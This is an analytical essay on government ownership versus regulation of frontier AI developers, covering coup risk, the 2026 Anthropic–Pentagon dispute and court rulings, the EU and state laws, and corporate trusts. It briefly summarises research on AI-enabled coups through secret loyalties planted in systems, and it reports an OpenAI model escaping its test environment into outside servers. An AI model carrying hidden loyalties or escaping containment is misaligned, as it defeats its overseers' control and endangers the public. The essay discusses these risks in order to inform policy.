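Bloomberg's warning about freedom mainly concerns what AI systems tell people. A government could also use AI systems to do the work of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. Some supporters of government ownership worry more about private companies, which might lose control of a dangerous system or let a foreign government steal it.

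### Orders that people can refuse

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A coup usually needs many people to cooperate. Suppose an illegal order requires 20 military units, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI replaces most of the soldiers and the order requires only two units, the chance that both obey is 81%. Real refusals tend to spread from one unit to another, so these numbers are only illustrative.

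*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could remove this check even in established democracies. A leader could replace staff with AI that obeys only that leader. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in a system that the army later adopts. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

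The list of likely plotters includes the leaders of AI projects as well as heads of state and military officials, so private ownership isn't safe either. Nationalizing OpenAI would take a dangerous tool away from its executives but give it to officials who already command an army and a police force, which no company does.

Among other safeguards, Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A government that owned the only frontier developer couldn't do that. It could train its AI to reject illegal orders, but whoever controlled the training could also remove that safeguard.

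### What Anthropic refused

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 tested whether a private supplier can refuse a government. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

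In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) wrote that AI wasn't yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He allowed that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defense.

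His objection to surveillance was that the law had fallen behind. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes wouldn't prevent that.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

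At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told military contractors that they could not "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, DW reported. It objected to giving a supplier a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious democratic argument, because voters can remove a president who misuses the army but have no such power over Amodei.

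### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. It won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation challenged there broke the first law and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

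Lin thought the government's behavior was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, because right after the designation the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic lost in Washington, D.C., on 25 September. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that someone "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" also required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that two of the three judges disagreed. They thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send the military updates that changed it. The dissenting judge would have required malice, according to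 Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The courts could both be right about what each law requires, because the laws are worded differently. Their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. judges attributed the government's actions to the failed negotiations, not to the speech.

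The D.C. judges also relied on two pieces of evidence that Claude might be unreliable for military use. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had apparently said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. According to Lin's order, the refusals were a problem with the ordinary commercial version at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix it. Amodei says the company never objected to a particular military operation.

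On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

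For now, the Pentagon can make contractors stop using Claude on Pentagon work, but Lin's ruling blocks Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms banned weapons development and battlefield management, which goes well beyond the two restrictions Lin described.

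### What a supplier's refusal is worth

Anthropic's refusal was a weaker check than a soldier's. A soldier can refuse at the moment of the order, but Anthropic's restrictions were only promises in a contract. The company couldn't see directly how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

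A government can also replace one supplier with another. An operation that needs 20 units may fail if one refuses, but a government with five AI suppliers needs only one to agree. If each independently had a 50% chance of refusing an improper request, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 3%. Buying from several providers protects a government against a disloyal supplier but makes each supplier's refusal less effective.

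Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Yet in July OpenAI said its military contracts did not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. Either the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for demanding, or OpenAI's wording gives the military more latitude than the limits Anthropic sought.

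Even a refusal that the government can get around may matter if it is public. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the public uproar forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned ten months later. Anthropic's refusal similarly turned a contract negotiation into a national argument about surveillance, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it.

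The government punished Anthropic without owning any of its shares. Seventeen former national-security officials warned the D.C. court that no developer could promise safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic could resist because it had many other customers, and it listed on the stock market in November at almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military might have given in.

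If the government had held half the votes at Anthropic, it could have sought the Pentagon's terms through its directors, without a public threat or a lawsuit. A 5% nonvoting stake wouldn't have allowed that, though it might have given the government a small financial reason not to punish the company.

The D.C. ruling also makes it harder to build AI that can refuse orders. A military needs to know that its systems will work in battle, so the judges had reason to worry about unexpected refusals. But if a model counts as a security risk because it might refuse an order, developers will hesitate to train military models to refuse even illegal orders.

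### The safety case for ownership

Supporters of nationalization can accept all this and still think private control is more dangerous. Competing companies have a reason to skimp on safety, since most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, and their executives may have billions of dollars of their own at stake. A government could delay a model's release without worrying about next quarter's sales.

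Companies do sometimes slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026). Internal checks had found more than 18,000 security problems that needed attention. But Amodei called the delay a significant concession, because the leading American companies are only a few months apart. A single national project wouldn't fall behind American rivals by waiting six weeks, but it would still lose 12% to 23% of America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months.

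Another worry is theft, because a frontier model is very expensive to train but is stored as a set of numbers that a thief can copy. A foreign government that has the numbers can run the model and train away its safeguards. A state project could vet its staff, isolate its computers and prosecute anyone who leaked its secrets.

Developers have also had trouble containing their own systems. The Hindustan Times opinion column *AI wars* recounts how, in July 2026, a model OpenAI was developing got out of its test environment and into another company's servers. Other developers' systems also reached outside computers without authorization that year. Supporters of nationalization ask why anyone should trust companies with much more capable models if they can't contain today's.

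In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known forecast that the government would take over AI development, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence or protect it from Chinese spies. He expected the companies to join through something like defense contracts, so the government might not own them outright. As of December 2026, the leading American developers are still private, but his forecast has a year or two left.

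Aschenbrenner wanted a government project partly so that the United States would beat China. Ackerman wants nationalization to restrain AI, and he is appalled that researchers who think AI might cause human extinction keep building it. A project designed to satisfy Aschenbrenner could frighten Ackerman more than the companies do, because it would pursue the same goal as the companies with the government's money.

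Public ownership would also leave some of the dangers in place. The Manhattan Project had military guards and strict secrecy, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its designs to the Soviet Union. A state laboratory that used OpenAI's methods could have had the same containment failure. To be safer, it would have to use its freedom from competition to take more time and care, and a regulator could require that care of private companies too.

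### One project or several

Part of the safety case is really an argument for having fewer developers. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A single project with a 10% chance would be safer than the five together, but one with a 25% chance would be slightly more dangerous.

Foreign developers reduce the benefit of merging. If three Chinese projects each carried the same 5% risk as the five American ones, merging the American projects into one would cut the total risk from 34% to 19%. Merging would also help less if the projects used similar methods, since their failures wouldn't be independent. An unsafe method might fail whether one project used it or five did.

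*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines whether to merge Western AGI efforts, which would probably require heavy US government involvement. A single project would give spies fewer targets and end racing between Western companies, and it could pool their money and computers. But it would concentrate power, and bureaucracy and the lack of competition could slow innovation.

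Slower innovation is a drawback for someone who wants to beat China, but it could be the main benefit of merging for someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. Better security can reduce oversight, because the measures that keep foreign spies out of a laboratory also keep out journalists and independent researchers who might expose an abuse.

Hadshar and Davidson think it's very unclear whether a merger would be good overall, but they tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They would rather improve whichever arrangement emerges than make a merger more likely. They don't estimate how much extra safety would justify the added risk of a coup.

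### Whether a national project would speed up the race

A larger American lead could reduce racing if China gave up hope of catching up and the United States used the extra time for safety. But China might respond to an American project by spending more on its own. Hadshar and Davidson leave open which effect would be larger.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that governments would race for superintelligence if they believed it would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but that the same belief makes the race extremely dangerous. If China believed it too, it might attack rather than wait to lose. Racing would also leave less time to learn how to control the system, and victory would give a few people in the winning country enormous power over everyone else.

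Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 3, a race between them at 1, and being the only one to hold back at 0. If racing alone is worth 4, each country should race no matter what the other does. If it is worth only 2, because a rushed system could escape control or provoke a war, each country should hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Aschenbrenner's argument fits the first case better, and Katzke and Futerman's fits the second.

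Rival governments find it hard to trust each other because neither can easily see what the other is training. A public commitment to an American national project would make trust even harder, since China could no longer dismiss the race as a contest between companies. But a government can race without owning AI developers, by giving them money, electricity and military contracts. It could also nationalize them to slow down, as Ackerman would presumably prefer.

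### Who owns the system and how many hold it

The table separates the effect of moving from private to public ownership from the effect of having fewer developers.

| Danger | Public instead of private ownership | Fewer developers |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing to beat an American rival | Little change if public developers still compete | Less pressure |
| Theft of a model | Possibly stricter security | Fewer targets |
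| A system escaping its developer's control | Little change if the methods are the same | Fewer chances of an accident |
| Executives seizing power | Less likely | More likely if the companies stay private |
| Officials seizing power | More likely | More likely |
| An arms race with China | Could go either way | Could go either way |

The risk of accidents depends mostly on the number of developers and how careful they are. A private monopoly would reduce competition too, although few people would trust its executives with that much power. The risk that officials will misuse AI depends much more on ownership, because a government that owns its AI supplier doesn't need an outside company's consent.

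The Sanders bill would leave the developers separate but give one public commission half the votes at each. Spies would still have to target each company separately, and each could still have its own accidents. But if the commission wanted to give the Pentagon what Anthropic had refused, it could use its votes to press every large American developer to agree. The commission's independence from the president and the military would therefore matter a great deal, and would depend on courts and Congress defending it.

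A government laboratory working alongside private companies wouldn't reduce the number of developers. If it built frontier models, it would add another possible source of accidents and give the military a supplier that couldn't easily refuse its requests. A modest public model like Apertus raises much less concern, because anyone can download it and it gives officials no exclusive power.

Several governments could also own one project together, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers, though it describes most of the work as unfinished. Merging the developers would reduce the number of possible accidents, and each government could stop the others from misusing the system, provided that none could run it alone. That condition would be essential because, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns, the first project to build AGI might become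 "a de facto world government".

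## Regulating privately owned AI

The safety case for government ownership mostly calls for powers that a government could also get by passing a law. Governments keep dangerous drugs off the market without owning the companies that make them. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, who was Slovenia's minister for digital transformation, want governments to treat AI the same way. In *Los gobiernos deben regular la IA, no ser sus dueños*, published by Project Syndicate in July 2026, they point out that a drug agency's job is to check that companies' drugs are safe and effective, and that nobody expects it to invent better drugs than the companies do.

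They also dispute that a government stake is "public" in any useful sense. In the version published by the Slovenian newspaper Delo, they argue that anyone can use a public good such as a park or a lighthouse, whereas shares give whichever government is in office power over a private company. They prefer independent agencies, safety standards, clear liability for harm and strict limits on officials moving between the regulator and the industry.

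### Testing a model like a drug

The US government gained its powers over drugs in stages. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that no law then governed the safety of such medicines and the scandal led Congress to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review drugs before sale. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days if the agency hadn't objected. In the early 1960s the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already sold abroad that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The refusal helped justify a large expansion of the agency's authority, according to AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration*. From 1962, companies had to wait for approval and prove that their drugs worked.

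Congress would face the same choice with AI. If a developer may release a model unless the regulator objects, an overworked regulator will let dangerous models through. If the developer needs approval first, an overworked regulator will keep useful models off the market.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say that independent oversight hasn't made the drug industry less innovative, but economists have argued about that for decades. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that companies introduced fewer than half as many new drugs per year after the 1962 drug law as before it. His critics replied that many of the missing drugs wouldn't have worked, and that new drugs had also become scarcer in countries without such a law. Delay would probably hurt AI developers more than drug companies. A patent lasts 20 years, so a ten-month review uses up a small part of a drug's commercial life, while a frontier model may face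 a better rival within months.

AI is also harder to test. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* explains that a drug regulator can judge whether a drug works by an agreed end point, such as lower blood pressure. A language model does thousands of jobs, and its developer can change it the day after the test. It can also do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they escaped a test environment. A rule that covered only releases would not have applied to that accident. The FDA controls experiments on people as well as sales, and an AI regulator would similarly need some authority over how developers train models and use them internally.

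### An owner's powers and a regulator's

An owner with enough votes can inspect a company's work, delay a release, demand changes and stop a project. The European Union has come closest to getting these powers by law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model, either directly or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary.

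The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic" risks. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such risks, the same figure as in the Sanders bill. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. If an evaluation gives the Commission good reason to fear a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

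California's law took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Developers write many of the rules that the state enforces, because the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own plan.

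New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The legislature's original version would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

| Power | Owner with a board majority | European Commission | California and New York | Federal government |
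|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Directors can question managers and see internal plans | Can demand documents and test the model | Receive reports | Sees models early if the developer agrees |
| Delay a release | Yes | No approval required, but can restrict a model on the European market | No | By request, or with an export order |
| Demand changes | Yes | Yes, to enforce the law or reduce a serious risk | Can make the developer follow its own plan | Only as a customer, or by bargaining |
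| Stop a project | Yes | Can remove a model from Europe, but can't stop its training | No | No general power |
| Largest fine | Doesn't need one, because it can replace the managers | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | None under the voluntary agreements |

The state fines are tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The European limit is much larger, since 3% of that one quarter's revenue would be about $500 million. A developer that expected to gain billions by releasing first might still accept that fine. For such a company, the Commission's power to remove the model from a market of 450 million people matters more than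 the fine.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in *Controlar a la IA antes de que sea demasiado tarde*, argue that the European law is already going wrong because its code of practice is voluntary and the EU has postponed many duties until December 2027. This criticism is only partly relevant to frontier AI, because the code is one way to comply with binding duties, and the postponed duties concern high-risk uses such as hiring, not the underlying models. The law's bigger limitation is that the Commission can't protect Europeans from an accident at a laboratory in California.

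### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of directors oversee the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

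The companies have promised to build much of what a regulator would ask for, but nobody can penalize a company that stops doing so. The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It does state that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

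Auditors are a weak point of the accord because the companies will choose them. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos likewise asks who would select the outside evaluators that Amodei proposes to place inside AI companies. Economists including Esther Duflo tested how much this matters in Gujarat, India, where factories used to pick and pay the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Congress could make the same changes to the accord without buying shares in the companies.

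### What no law yet provides

None of the European or American laws requires a regulator's approval before a developer releases a frontier model. China requires a security assessment but uses it largely to control political content. Western regulators also cannot order a developer to stop training a model that looks too dangerous to finish. The American state laws require developers to provide information about their internal use of models but give nobody the power to forbid that use.

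Some of what Sanders wants would be hard to write as a safety rule. His commissioners could oppose a product because it would eliminate too many jobs. A legislature could tax automation or require notice of layoffs, but a regulator that could reject any harmful business decision would have nearly as much control as an owner.

Models that anyone can download are also a problem for regulation and government ownership alike. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* argues against nationalization on the grounds that governments can restrict access to uranium but not to code that has already spread across borders. A government can tell a company not to publish its next model, but neither fining the company nor voting as its owner will recover one that people have already copied.

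The American laws may not last either, because the White House (2026) has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. If Congress adopted it without adding its own requirements, little would remain except the voluntary accord.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

The federal government has already delayed a release without owning a share of the developer or relying on a statute. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, led to a voluntary system in which developers can show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

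On 26 June OpenAI said that it was postponing the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, and that about 20 business customers could get early access. OpenAI said publicly that it had shared its partners' details with the authorities. Altman reportedly went further with staff, telling them that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

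Altman had no objection to extensive safety tests, but he wrote on X that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it shouldn't become the standard.

The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the export order of 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two best models and led Anthropic to shut them down. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore one of them to some "trusted" American organizations, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI with a similar order, but the order on Anthropic's models may have been enough pressure.

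Both episodes show that a good law would add a public standard that applies equally to all developers. OpenAI's customers couldn't read the standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet, and a smaller developer couldn't tell whether it would get the same treatment. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the still-confidential framework for these reviews.

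### Where the critics of ownership disagree

Bloomberg's allies disagree about how closely the government should regulate AI companies. In his R Street Institute essay, Thierer warns against government ownership, licensing, compliance mandates and extensive reviews. He thinks new products come from companies that can experiment without asking permission, and that bureaucracies are good at preserving what already exists. He would presumably oppose an FDA for AI almost as firmly as a 50% government stake in AI companies.

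Huddleston and DeHaven want government and industry to develop "transparent, voluntary frameworks" for safety. The June framework was voluntary but not transparent, and it soon led to officials vetting customers. Huddleston and DeHaven are right to worry about informal pressure, but a voluntary system is especially open to it because a company can't challenge in court a request it agreed to. A law with published tests and a deadline would limit officials as well as companies.

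Thierer answers that officials abuse formal powers too. He cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' jokes. Carr relied on the broad legal standard of "the public interest". The example is strong evidence against giving an AI regulator a vague standard, but much weaker evidence against letting it block a model that fails a specified test, such as one for whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

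Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for a federal law on severe AI risks, which is almost the opposite of Thierer's view but reflects the same distrust of unchecked officials. It argues that the law would achieve little unless Congress also restricted the export powers that the administration used as a "kill switch" on Anthropic's models, because a president could otherwise ignore the new procedure whenever it was inconvenient. People who fear arbitrary power can therefore support regulation if it replaces informal pressure instead of adding to it.

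### Captured or outmatched regulators

Supporters of ownership can reply that regulators often end up serving the companies they oversee. Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who explained that an agency responsible for an industry's performance comes "to identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". AI developers already have a lot of influence. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* presents the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with a federal institute in 2024 as proof that Washington let the industry lead. That reading is harsh, because the federal institute had no power to compel either company to do anything.

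Government ownership wouldn't fix the kind of regulatory capture Kahn described, because it would make the government even more responsible for the companies' success and give it a financial interest in their profits. As a less drastic step, Congress could fund an AI regulator with application fees like those the FDA charges. Drug companies' fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, which is an obvious danger to its independence, but a company owes its application fee whether or not the agency approves the drug. Congress could also bar the regulator's senior staff from joining an AI developer for several years.

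A government-appointed director would still learn of a company's plans sooner than most regulators, but a government can monitor a company from the inside without owning it. American bank regulators keep examiners working at the largest banks all year. Regulators don't always act promptly on what they find, though. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had found serious weaknesses there but were slow to make the bank fix them. A government director with the same information could have been just as slow.

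The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. In an article carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, the economist Mariana Mazzucato blames the state's loss of knowledge on higher private pay and decades of outsourcing to consultants. A government that owned half of every developer would have the same shortage, because it would need people who could judge each company's plans. The Sanders bill's ban on commissioners who recently worked for an AI company would guard against capture, but it would also rule out some of the best-informed candidates.

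A regulator needs fewer experts than a public developer because it only has to test the models. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do this. The institute therefore has some of the expertise a regulator would need, but it lacks a regulator's powers and can't force a developer to hand over a model.

### Companies with a public purpose

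A private company can also bind itself to consider people other than its shareholders. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The law lets directors put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them. Only shareholders, not people injured by a model, can sue over how directors balance these interests, and at a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

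Anthropic has added a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. Since the company's stock-market listing in November, the trust's single special share has let it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can replace directors who refuse to dismiss him.

The seven founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them could presumably decide. Ordinary shareholders have the remaining 49.9%. If the government bought 5% of the ordinary shares, it would have about 2.5% of the votes on these matters and no part in choosing most of the board. Even half the ordinary shares would give it only about a quarter of the votes. The Sanders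 bill avoids this by requiring new shares of every class, which would presumably give the Treasury a share equal to the trust's.

The trust's independence in practice is uncertain. Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and considers it more a body for good governance than for AI safety. The board also has a safety committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Anthropic warns investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable projects. But thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company won't slow the whole frontier by itself, since it expects competitors to carry on. A trust can restrain only its own company's directors, so it can't prevent that competition.

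Schneier and Sanders are more dismissive. They write that OpenAI and then Anthropic began by promising to develop AI more responsibly than the big technology companies, and that market incentives co-opted both. Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two restrictions for the Pentagon is some evidence against this view, but its managers made that decision, so it doesn't show what the trust would do if the managers chose profit.

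OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the business. This power doesn't depend on the size of its stake, which was about 26% when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 and has probably shrunk with later fundraising. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. New York's legislature considered and dropped the same power to stop releases. At OpenAI, however, a private committee holds that power, and the foundation and the business had almost the same people on their boards at the start.

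OpenAI made some of these commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the reorganization. On safety questions, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The two officials could take OpenAI to court if it broke those commitments, a means of public enforcement that doesn't exist at Anthropic. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, though in June it was reportedly thinking of waiting until 2027. Once it is listed, its directors would sometimes have to ignore the new shareholders' interests, and the attorneys general would have to be willing to enforce that against one of the most valuable companies in the world.

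## Sharing the gains through taxes and funds

If AI companies pay too little tax, Bloomberg wants the government "to fix the tax code" rather than take shares in them. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), who also oppose state ownership, don't think the code is broken. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, written for the Tax Foundation, they argue that it needs no special provision for AI. An editorial from Bloomberg's own company, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026), opposed new taxes on AI services and investment three months before his column. His position is compatible with the editorial's, since he could still favor a higher tax on profits. But a tax on services is one of the few that would raise money from a company with no profits.

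### What the present taxes miss

The federal corporate tax takes 21% of profits, so a company without profits owes nothing. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third.

Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is misleading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing notes that investors could swap for shares. The notes became more valuable because Anthropic did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Over the same six months, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent, according to thezvi.

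Past losses also reduce later tax. Anthropic's operating losses from the start of 2024 to September 2026 add up to about $12 billion. If it earned $20 billion next year and could deduct all of those losses, it would pay tax on $8 billion and owe $1.7 billion instead of $4.2 billion. (Taxable losses differ from the ones in a prospectus, so this is only an illustration.)

Bloomberg could fairly reply that the government will get its money later. Investors value Anthropic so highly because they expect enormous profits, and if they are right, the Treasury will collect 21% of those profits. The government also collects income tax from employees when their shares vest, whether or not the company makes a profit. Schrager points out that other industries will also pay more tax if AI makes them more productive.

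The government might never tax the rise in value of an AI company's shares. An American who sells shares at a profit pays up to 23.8% of the gain, but someone who keeps them pays nothing. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If they sold everything, they would owe up to $36 billion. If they kept the shares until they died, their heirs could sell at once and owe no income tax on the gain, because the law treats heirs as having bought the shares at their price on the day of death.

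The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and donors generally owe no tax on the gains in shares they give to charity. The government could collect at most about $7 billion on the rest. Congress could change this by taxing gains at death. Taxing them every year would bring in money sooner, but four justices in *Moore* raised doubts about whether such a tax would be constitutional.

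Unleash Prosperity's *Tech Companies Feel the Bern* (2026) adds up the taxes governments already collect on profits, which are 21% for the federal government, about 5% for the states and 23.8% on dividends and gains. Each tax applies only to what the last one left, so an investor who pays the top rate keeps about 57 cents of each dollar of profit. Under the Sanders bill that investor would keep about 29 cents. But pension funds, university endowments and most foreign investors pay no American tax on their gains. They still bear the corporate tax, because the company pays it before distributing anything. That is a good reason to prefer a higher corporate rate to a higher rate on capital gains.

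### Who gained from Anthropic's listing

Bloomberg also expects AI profits to spread as companies list on the stock market. Grover Norquist, the president of Americans for Tax Reform, makes the same argument in *The Government Should Not Own the Means of Production in America*. He says that more than 60% of Americans now own stock, up from less than 7% in 1960.

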